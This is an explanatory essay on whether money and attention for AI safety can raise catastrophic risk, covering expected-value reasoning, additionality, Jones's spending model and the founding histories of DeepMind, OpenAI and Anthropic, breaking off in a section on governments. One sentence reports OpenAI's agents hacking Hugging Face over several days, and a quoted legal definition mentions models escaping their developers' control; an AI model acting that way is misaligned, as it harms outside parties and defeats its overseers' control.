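# Whether money and attention for AI safety can do harm, and how to allocate them

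## What is at issue and the terms it needs

AI safety is work that aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. It includes technical work, such as research on how to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon, and political work, such as drafting laws and treaties. Foundations, companies and governments pay for this work, and campaigners try to draw public attention to the danger. They generally expect more money and attention to make a catastrophe less likely. Some critics, including people in the field, think part of the effort has made one more likely.

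For example, suppose a donor pays researchers to make an AI model more dependable, so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and invents fewer facts. The researchers succeed and publish their method, and a company applies it to its product. Customers trust the product more and buy more of it, and the company spends the extra revenue on training a stronger model, which it finishes some months earlier than it otherwise would have. The donation has made the current model safer but left less time to prepare for the next one. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how much safer the first model became, how much sooner the second arrived and how dangerous the second is. It also depends on whether the company would have paid for the same research without the donor.

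### Safety, alignment and capabilities

A model's capabilities are the tasks it can perform and how well it can perform them, roughly as defined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert survey of AI's risks by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. The report's glossary defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. This definition covers harms of every size, but the dispute over money for AI safety is mostly about very large ones.

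Alignment is the part of technical safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. It concerns what a system tends to do, while capabilities are what it can do, so a more capable model is not necessarily better aligned. An aligned model can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques that give people fine control over an AI system also give that control to people who want to use it to cause a catastrophe. According to the paper, whether a given piece of alignment work raises the risk of misuse is an empirical question.

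Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

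Many people who fund AI safety worry about something far worse than 50 deaths. They use the term "existential risk" for the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

### Expected value and the counterfactual

Donors have to decide before they know how the work will turn out. The usual tool is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

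Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, and a research project has an even chance of lowering it to 9 percent. The project's expected value is then a risk reduction of half a percentage point (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0).

That figure is the value of the research. To find the value of the grant, the donor has to compare what happens with the grant to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that a company would have paid for the same project anyway. The grant then has only a one-in-four chance of making a difference, so its expected value falls to an eighth of a point (0.25 × 0.5). The share of funded work that nobody else would have done is called its additionality, which here is one quarter.

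*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) argues that some safety work has close to zero additionality, meaning that nearly all of it would happen without outside funding. Safer products protect a company's brand and help it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company will pay for safety up to the point where another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. Outside funding for work the company would have paid for anyway therefore adds little. California also uses a counterfactual test in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information a model provides if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere.

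So far the worst a grant can do is waste money. Now let success have a side effect, as in the case of the donor and the dependable model. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the existential risk from superhuman AI by about one percentage point, and he called the estimate very uncertain. Take that rate, and suppose that the successful project also brings the dangerous system forward by eighteen months. Success removes one point of risk through the research and adds a point and a half through lost time. The risk ends at 10.5 percent. The researchers did exactly what they promised, and the world is more dangerous than if nobody had paid them. (Averaged over all the cases, the grant adds about 0.06 points, because low additionality shrinks the harm along with the benefit.)

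The smaller a project's benefit, the less it has to speed up AI development to cancel that benefit, so this can happen even if it is hard to believe that any one grant could move an industry by eighteen months. At McAleese's rate, a project that removes a hundredth of a point of risk loses its whole benefit if it brings the dangerous system forward by four days.

The calculation assumes that getting superhuman AI sooner is worse, though McAleese himself treats that as an open question. A superhuman AI that did what people wanted could protect them from other disasters, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. The risk from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes is only about one in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points for each year of delay. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies pose a larger risk. If all these other dangers together added more than one percentage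 point of risk a year, speeding up AI would be safer.

Delay also has drawbacks within AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company whose systems can be misused, or can act against its intentions, in every month they are in use. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to these risks at the current level.

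Good work can backfire in other ways besides speed. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes a developer who accepts more risk than society should, though not unlimited risk. Research that brings a system's risk just under the developer's limit may lead to its release while it is still far too dangerous by anyone else's standards. Successful work can also prevent warning signs, which are visible AI failures, short of catastrophe, that raise concern among companies, governments or the public. In a recent example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over several days. And when a donor pays for something a company would have bought, the company can spend the savings on capabilities. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* raises this last possibility but plays it down because the companies' safety budgets are so small.

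Grants can have so many good and bad effects that it can be hard to tell even whether a grant does more good than harm. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, thinks the odds that his own work does good are worse than 51 to 49, and that they approach "50+ε%" as he learns of more considerations. Schmied (2026) quotes him in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* and puts the chance that AI safety as a whole has done more good than harm at perhaps 60 percent. Neither concludes that people should stop working on AI safety, and Karnofsky calls it a great cause to work in.

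### Differential progress

One response is to look for work that advances safety faster than capabilities and so narrows the gap between them. This is known as differential progress, and the idea comes from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) starts from the premise that governments probably cannot stop a technology that is feasible and would make a lot of money, because too many independent powers could develop it and no ban would be completely effective. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but for others a single breach could end humanity. Bostrom thought people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology,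 that means having vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before anyone has new biological weapons. An advance that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security.

Bostrom included superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, among the technologies worth promoting, which is odd given what came later. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against the other risks.

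*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applied the principle within AI research itself. Suppose two researchers raise the same model's score on a safety test by the same amount, one without changing its general abilities and the other by making it more capable overall. Only the first has clearly improved the balance between safety and capabilities, since a more capable model avoids some mistakes but can also do more damage. Capability spillover is the extent to which safety work makes AI systems more capable. One of the paper's examples is training a model on people's preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to please them may become smarter. *Safetywashing* (2024) defines differential progress in much the same way and adds that companies can exploit the overlap between safety and capabilities by advertising a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety.

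Differential progress is a useful but narrow test. It compares changes in a model's safety with changes in its abilities, so it misses some harms that don't come from changes to the model itself. The donor's method might not raise a single capability score, but the stronger model still came sooner because customers paid for it.

### Who pays, and for what

Foundations have the most freedom to choose what they fund. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes recruiting and training new people. It has given grants to a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and to an institute through which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman hopes to bring leading mathematicians into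 AI safety. It also has staff working on AI policy in Washington.

AI companies support safety work with salaries and compute, the computing power that their models run on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* divides a company's compute among serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. Its reference case assumes shares of 45, 50 and 5 percent, respectively, rather than measuring them. Companies also decide whether to use methods outsiders develop and when to release the resulting models.

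Governments can fund safety research, impose requirements on AI developers, or encourage others to fund research. California requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents. Singapore organised a meeting of experts in May 2026 to attract public and private money to safety research, so that the research keeps pace with AI capabilities. The meeting led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

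Campaign groups such as ControlAI spend their money on publicity and explaining the danger to politicians. They can buy little research, but a law they help to pass binds companies that would never have adopted a safety method by choice.

### Four views, and the facts that divide them

Four positions on this spending recur:

1. Far too little money goes to AI safety, because, as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) puts it, humanity is "pouring vast resources" into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe.
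2. Warnings about AI and money for safety have sped AI up, by drawing talent, investment and ambition to the technology and by helping to start some of the companies that now lead it.
3. Safety research brings dangerous systems into use sooner, because it removes the faults that would have made their developers hesitate.
4. Money should go to policy and to slowing AI down, because without regulation, as *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues, cautious companies adopt safety measures and fall behind while reckless ones pull ahead.

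A person can hold several of these views at once. For example, someone who believes that safety research speeds up the release of AI systems has a reason to prefer policy work, and may also think that policy work gets far too little money.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is how fast AI would have advanced if safety-minded people had never founded, funded or joined the companies that build it. If rivals were close behind, those people changed who leads but had little effect on the pace. Another question is how large capability spillover is in practice, and whether it is large only for certain kinds of research.

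The argument about early release depends on whether a frontier developer would release a model it knows is unsafe. Research that fixes the known faults brings the release closer if the developer would otherwise hold the model back. If the developer would release it anyway, the research only makes the release less dangerous.

The case for policy work assumes that governments can slow a profitable technology, which Bostrom doubted in 2002. It also assumes that spending on policy will still have an effect even if technology companies respond to a larger campaign with more lobbying. All four views depend on additionality, which concerns where money already goes and which work would stop if a particular donor withdrew.

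## The view that far too little is spent on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues for spending much more on AI safety. When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each death it prevents at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. So if AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and money can lower that chance, Americans should be willing to pay a great deal.

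Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people it infected. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response, mostly because people stayed at home. He claims only that societies make sacrifices on this scale for risks of this size, not that 4 percent was the right amount. His figure of 1 percent for existential risk from AI is also low by the standards of the field. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

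The argument doesn't require anyone to care about future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use implies they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

### Jones's model

Jones models one person who stands for everyone. In the first period this person divides an income, y, between consumption, c, and reducing the risk from AI, x. At the end of the period there is a single chance of extinction, δ(x), which falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of their life, which is worth V. A discount factor, β, makes that future count for slightly less than the present. The person chooses x to get the highest total of

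u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the well-being that comes from consumption. Moving a dollar from consumption to risk reduction costs u′(c), the well-being that the last dollar of consumption would have brought. The same dollar lowers the risk by −δ′(x), which adds −δ′(x) × βV. The person should keep moving dollars until the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

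To turn this into a rule about shares of income, Jones uses the elasticity of risk to spending, η. This is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, or −δ′(x) × x / δ(x). Multiplying both sides of the equation by x and substituting η gives u′(c) × x = η × δ(x) × βV. Dividing both sides by u′(c) × c then gives

x/c = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c) × c).

If s is the share of income that goes to reducing risk, then x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). The last term on the right is the value of the person's remaining life in dollars, divided by their consumption. In words:

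s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life relative to a year's consumption).

Jones puts in numbers that he considers low. He assumes an elasticity of 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending turns a risk of 1 percent into 0.9999 percent. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, and $10 million is about 180 times that. The rule then gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

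and s is also about 1.8 percent. In dollars, that is roughly $1,000 per person. At that point another 1 percent of spending would cost $10 and lower the risk by one in a million, which is also worth $10 if a life is worth $10 million.

### The baseline and the simulations

The elasticity changes with the amount already spent, so a fuller answer needs a curve that relates spending to risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75 percent. In the full text from March 2025, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent.

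That is far more than 1.8 percent, mainly because the elasticity at that point on the curve is 0.275, more than 27 times the figure in the short example. Jones also varies the assumptions one at a time. The best share drops to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of them. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the simulations. It was zero in 33.1 percent, mostly because the risk was so small, or spending reduced it so little, that even the first dollar cost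 more than it gained. With the other baseline values unchanged, optimal spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if money can remove only a tenth of the risk.

These annual percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. The first dollar does a little better than the average but still returns only about 40 cents, so by this calculation the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

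The discrepancy seems to arise because the first period lasts ten years, but Jones compares the value of life with a single year's consumption. Using ten years' consumption lowers the ratio from 180 to 18. The length of the period also affects the short example, where the $1,000 is a total. It comes to 1.8 percent of consumption if people spend it in one year, but 0.18 percent a year if they spread it over a decade.

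There is still a good case for spending far more than today. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion, about a third of one percent of US GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is $294 for each of 340 million Americans, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. The baseline curve implies a reduction of only 0.0012 points. But the most useful projects could come first, so a curve that has to cover several years' worth of GDP is a poor guide to what the first few billion dollars would buy. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is more than 300 times the reduction needed to justify $100 billion, and the research he had in mind cost a tiny fraction of that sum.

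Jones is more confident that spending should rise than he is about the right amount. He told Dave Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Why companies and governments might spend too little

A company that slows down to make its AI safer bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Jones describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company expects its rivals to race whatever it does, thinks it may be safer than they are, and so races too. He suggests that a tax on the chips used for AI could pay for safety research. Companies do pay for safety that serves their own interests, but those interests give them no reason to keep paying until the public is safe enough.

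Countries have a similar problem. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) finds Jones's main conclusion "incontrovertible" on its face but asks who would spend the money. If American research prevents extinction, people everywhere survive, including those in countries that paid nothing. If the United States instead limits its own AI development, other countries may speed theirs up.

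Chevalier tests this with asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone and that no country can avert for its own citizens alone. She estimates that US spending on asteroid defence, which she puts generously at $3 billion, halved the chance that an asteroid would devastate the country. She calculates from the cost and the size of the risk that the government acted as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million. The equivalent figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, reduced from $10 million because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives. Her estimate is rough, and she gives two possible reasons for the gap. People may mind extinction less than the same number of separate deaths, which would undermine Jones's use of the $10 million figure. Or they may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. In that case the low spending is a mistake, and governments are likely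 to repeat it with AI, where the probabilities are even harder to judge.

### What a planner would pay to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to remove the risk. They imagine AI that can do every job better than people and takes over the important decisions. The economy grows very fast if the AI's goals match human interests, but people die out at once if they don't. The AI may also start with good goals but be unable to correct them when circumstances change, in which case people die out 50 years later.

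The planner compares this gamble with a world in which the AI is certain to be safe but people give up a fixed share of their consumption every year, forever. The price of safety is the largest share the planner would be willing to have them give up. If growth is 30 percent a year and future well-being is discounted at 3 percent, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

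Growiec and Prettner also try much lower odds, in line with the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for his scepticism about AI risk. They assume a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of goals that the AI cannot correct. The planner would still pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year at every combination of growth and discount rates they try, and about 25 percent at the rates above.

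The planner would pay this much partly because safe AI would make people richer. If the economy grew by 5 percent a year instead of 30, the price the planner would pay to avoid the 10 percent risk would fall from 87.5 to 71 percent. The calculation also assumes that extra wealth keeps adding a fair amount to well-being, however rich people become. If it adds much less, which Growiec and Prettner think is more realistic, the planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent.

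They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety. But the planner in their model pays to remove the risk completely, which nobody can currently buy. The model doesn't relate dollars spent to risk removed, so it can't show how much of the risk, if any, another billion dollars would remove.

### If spending does little, or makes things worse

Jones's model includes such a relation, but he has to assume how strong it is. In his own slides, he calls the argument from the value of life "incomplete" until someone can say how effective the spending is. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, marked the elasticity of 0.01 with two question marks in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He notes that during Covid, people knew what the precautions were and what they cost. It is much less clear what an investment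 in preventing an AI catastrophe would consist of.

The best share of income to spend depends heavily on this elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the share drops from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent. If it is zero, people should spend nothing, however large the risk and however valuable their lives. If it is negative, more spending makes extinction more likely. The right-hand side of the rule is then negative, so no positive share of income can satisfy it. The best spending on such work is zero, and it would even be worth paying to stop it.

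In the model, risk can only fall as spending rises, so Jones's simulations leave out cases where spending does harm and may make spending look better than it is. Under a forum post titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000), one commenter pointed out that many people trying to reduce the risk from AI accuse others in the field of increasing it. These accusations are a reason not to assume the elasticity is positive, though they don't prove it is negative.

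Suppose the whole field had a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the odds Karnofsky gives as the upper limit for his own work. The expected effect would then be a fiftieth of what it would be if the work were sure to help. An elasticity of 0.01 becomes 0.0002, and the 1.8 percent becomes 0.036 percent, or about $20 per American. Across the country that is still nearly $7 billion, several times the $1 billion or so that Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. If the odds were reversed, so that the work was slightly more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, the best amount to spend would be zero.

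The high value of life strengthens the case for spending on AI safety, but it also increases the loss if that spending does harm. If $100 billion of safety work lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth $340 billion to Americans. If it raised the risk by that much, they would lose $340 billion on top of the $100 billion spent. A large willingness to pay is therefore a good reason to find out which work helps, but it isn't evidence that the projects now being considered for funding do.

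### Total spending and the next grant

Jones's idea of reducing risk covers more than safety research. The 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid was mostly lost output, and the closest equivalent for AI might be slower development. Jones lists slowing down as one strategy, along with building AI for narrow purposes such as medical research. Lashkari also doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. So a society could be doing far too little about AI risk even if its safety researchers already had all the money they could use well.

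The model answers a question about total spending: how much should everyone together give up? A donor has to decide whether one particular grant is worth making, given what others already fund. If society should spend $100 billion and spends much less, there are probably good projects without money. But the donor may not be able to find them, or the people who could run them may be busy, and the next proposal on the desk may still be useless. The reverse is possible too. Someone who thinks the right total is quite small can still fund an excellent project that everyone else has overlooked. (How quickly returns fall as a field grows is a question for the section on choosing among research directions.)

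A donor also needs to set a higher bar than Jones does. At $10 million a life, a $1 million grant is worth its cost if it prevents a tenth of a death on average. If only American lives are counted, the grant has to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 3.4 billion. If its additionality is only one quarter, the project has to achieve four times as much. But if another charity can save a life for $10,000, the same $1 million would save 100 people there. To match that, an AI safety grant would have to lower the risk by about one in 3.4 million, a thousand times more than the government's value of life requires.

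The required reduction in extinction risk is much smaller if we count the rest of the world's eight billion people, and perhaps future generations. But no one can measure changes that small, so a donor has to judge whether a project is more likely to help than to harm, and by how much, from evidence about how AI companies and governments respond to the work.

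## The view that warnings and safety money sped up AI

The history of the companies that build advanced AI is the best evidence of how people respond to warnings about it. People who feared the technology helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics conclude that these founders and funders started the race they wanted to prevent.

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, criticized effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, for speeding up AI. Alexander Berger described the criticism, which Nielsen had made on Twitter, in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021). In Berger's account, Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of the movement's worry about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI as a whole. Berger was then co-head of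 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which had given OpenAI $30 million four years earlier. He didn't say that Nielsen was right or that faster progress was clearly bad, but he said he hadn't seen the movement grapple much with the idea.

Berger also argued more generally that drawing attention to the far future, which few people think about, could do harm. Suppose a campaign persuades many more people to think about how humanity could end, and one in every 1,000 of them decides to end it. If destroying the world is more than 1,000 times easier than protecting it, the campaign does harm overall. With AI, the harm doesn't require malice, because someone who hears that AI will be the most powerful technology in history may decide to build it, perhaps hoping to do so more safely than others would.

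Nielsen (2025) has since argued, in *ASI existential risk*, that much alignment research also speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. His earlier charge was about people and companies, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has supported part of it. On 3 February 2023 Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky helped found the field of alignment and, as TIME noted, has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI will probably kill everyone.

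Altman gave his reasons in the post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced. He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get money when hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously, and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he is a good source on that decision but a much weaker one on DeepMind's funding. He may also have been teasing. Yudkowsky had criticised him in public two months earlier, and later that February Altman posted a selfie of the two of them with the musician Grimes.

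### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Legg already thought AI was dangerous, and in 2011 he called it his number one risk for the century.

Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference that the investor Peter Thiel helped fund. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing. Business Insider, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, reports that Hassabis had prepared for a year and, knowing that Thiel loved chess, talked to him about how the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel agreed to see all three DeepMind founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, the company's first significant investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, invested in two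 later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

There is good evidence that Yudkowsky's circle brought DeepMind and its first big investor together. It is less clear that his warnings did so, because the people at the conference believed in the power of AI as well as fearing it, and an investor could have shared their enthusiasm and ignored their fear.

It is also uncertain whether DeepMind could have found the money elsewhere. According to a 2026 review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had given up on investing further, because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Replacing Thiel in 2010 might therefore have been hard, so the introduction looks important. But if AI was mainstream two years later, a company like DeepMind could probably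 have raised money then, and the introduction may have sped up the field by two years at most.

DeepMind remained short of money, which led its founders to sell to Google in 2014. Google's position then gave others a reason to start a rival.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

By this time the warnings had reached Elon Musk and Altman. In August 2014 Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later, in an email that came out years afterward in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first.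 Musk, Altman and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015.

This is the best-documented case of fear leading to a new AI developer, because the founders wrote down their reasoning at the time. Their writing doesn't show that fear of extinction was their main motive. People can object to Google controlling a powerful technology without thinking it will kill anyone, and founders of research laboratories usually want to make discoveries and become famous for them.

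Musk later did much the same again. In *AI #2* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Musk was worried about AI and wanted to start another company, this time to compete with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought Musk meant well but begged him not to. Musk founded xAI that year. Safety was again only one of his reasons, as he also disliked what he saw as ChatGPT's political slant.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

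In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. In return Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. The money was a gift for general support, so the foundation received no shares and OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and the foundation then proposed this larger arrangement.

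Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains why the foundation funded OpenAI. The foundation wanted a close relationship with one of the few companies that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

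The same document acknowledges that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. It doesn't discuss whether $30 million might speed that work up, although the foundation said it couldn't convey all its thinking about the size of the grant. It also discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a reason to want an outsider's opinion of the decision, though they don't show that it was wrong.

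Hoffman (2017), an outsider, objected within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, which he thought was an endorsement as a serious AI safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy had hoped that its involvement would make safety work more respectable among AI researchers. On Hoffman's account, it also made an AI developer more respectable among people who worried about safety.

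The money may have mattered more than Hoffman supposed. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. The $30 million grant would be nearly a quarter of the donations received, compared with 3 percent of the pledges.

OpenAI had existed for more than a year by the time of the grant, so the grant cannot have created it. People disagree about whether it sped OpenAI up. Defenders of the grant think that without it OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, and so would have set up its for-profit arm and turned to investors before 2019, when Microsoft put in $1 billion. In that case the grant may have slowed OpenAI down a little. Critics reply that AI research is unpredictable, so a laboratory that can afford more experiments is more likely to have an impressive result to show investors when it needs them. Both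 arguments are plausible guesses about what OpenAI would have done with a smaller budget.

The benefits are about as hard to establish. Little is public about what Karnofsky achieved on the board. He left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found a competitor. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

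### Anthropic

The competitor was Anthropic, and several of its founders had already done much to advance AI capabilities. The journalist Karen Hao tells the story in her history of OpenAI. In 2017 one of Dario Amodei's teams developed a way to train AI systems on people's preferences, and tested it by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on something closer to real human values, which required a language model that could hold a meaningful conversation. He and other safety researchers therefore joined the colleague who had built GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, and trained much larger versions.

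Amodei then argued that OpenAI should make its models bigger as fast as it could but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe before less careful companies caught up. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. OpenAI trained the model and began offering other companies access in June 2020, sooner than Amodei had intended. DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models.

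This is stronger evidence for the charge than anything about DeepMind's first investor. People who had come to work on safety did the capabilities research themselves, for a safety-related reason, and at least one competitor reacted. Christiano, who worked with Amodei on the training method, has defended the faster pace. He thinks there was a real danger that, if AI research had gone more slowly while chips kept improving, developers could later have made a sudden leap by using all the spare computing power at once. He guesses that reducing this danger did more good than all the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed.

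Amodei, his sister and several colleagues fell out with Altman and left to found Anthropic in 2021. They hurried partly because their own research implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising and that a new company would soon be unable to catch up. Tallinn led the first investment round of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a large donor to effective altruism, led a $580 million round in 2022.

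Anthropic's two early rounds together came to less than a tenth of the $8 billion that Amazon later invested. But the early investors came in before Anthropic had a product, and a new company's first money is usually the hardest to raise. The safety community also supplied staff, since career advisers and well-known researchers encouraged engineers to apply.

Anthropic's early conduct can be read as evidence for or against this view. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors in a presentation that it would spend $1 billion on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Amodei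 argues that a company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety rules. That could be true even if Anthropic also made its competitors move faster.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Safety money also pays to train people who may later use their skills for other work. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI developers can train and test systems on office tasks, and its stated goal is to automate all work.

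The two jobs need similar knowledge. A researcher who knows which tasks AI systems fail at, and how performance improves with more training, knows which training tasks a developer will want to buy. Some people in AI safety felt that their donations had paid to train the people behind a capabilities start-up.

The founders' careers and Epoch's funding are on record, but the claim that the funding led to the company is a guess. All three could have found work in AI without Epoch. They also did not abandon a cause they believed in. They argue openly that automation will make people much richer and should come sooner, so a donor who wanted to avoid this outcome could have learned something by asking them.

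A single start-up is not evidence of how common such moves are. Nielsen points out that many prominent people who worry about AI have turned down fortunes they could have made by building it, and have taken safety jobs that pay well, but less. Those decisions get less attention than a new company.

### Governments

People who warn about AI say it could become powerful enough to overpower humanity. An official who believes this may want to stop its development, or to make sure no other country gets it first.

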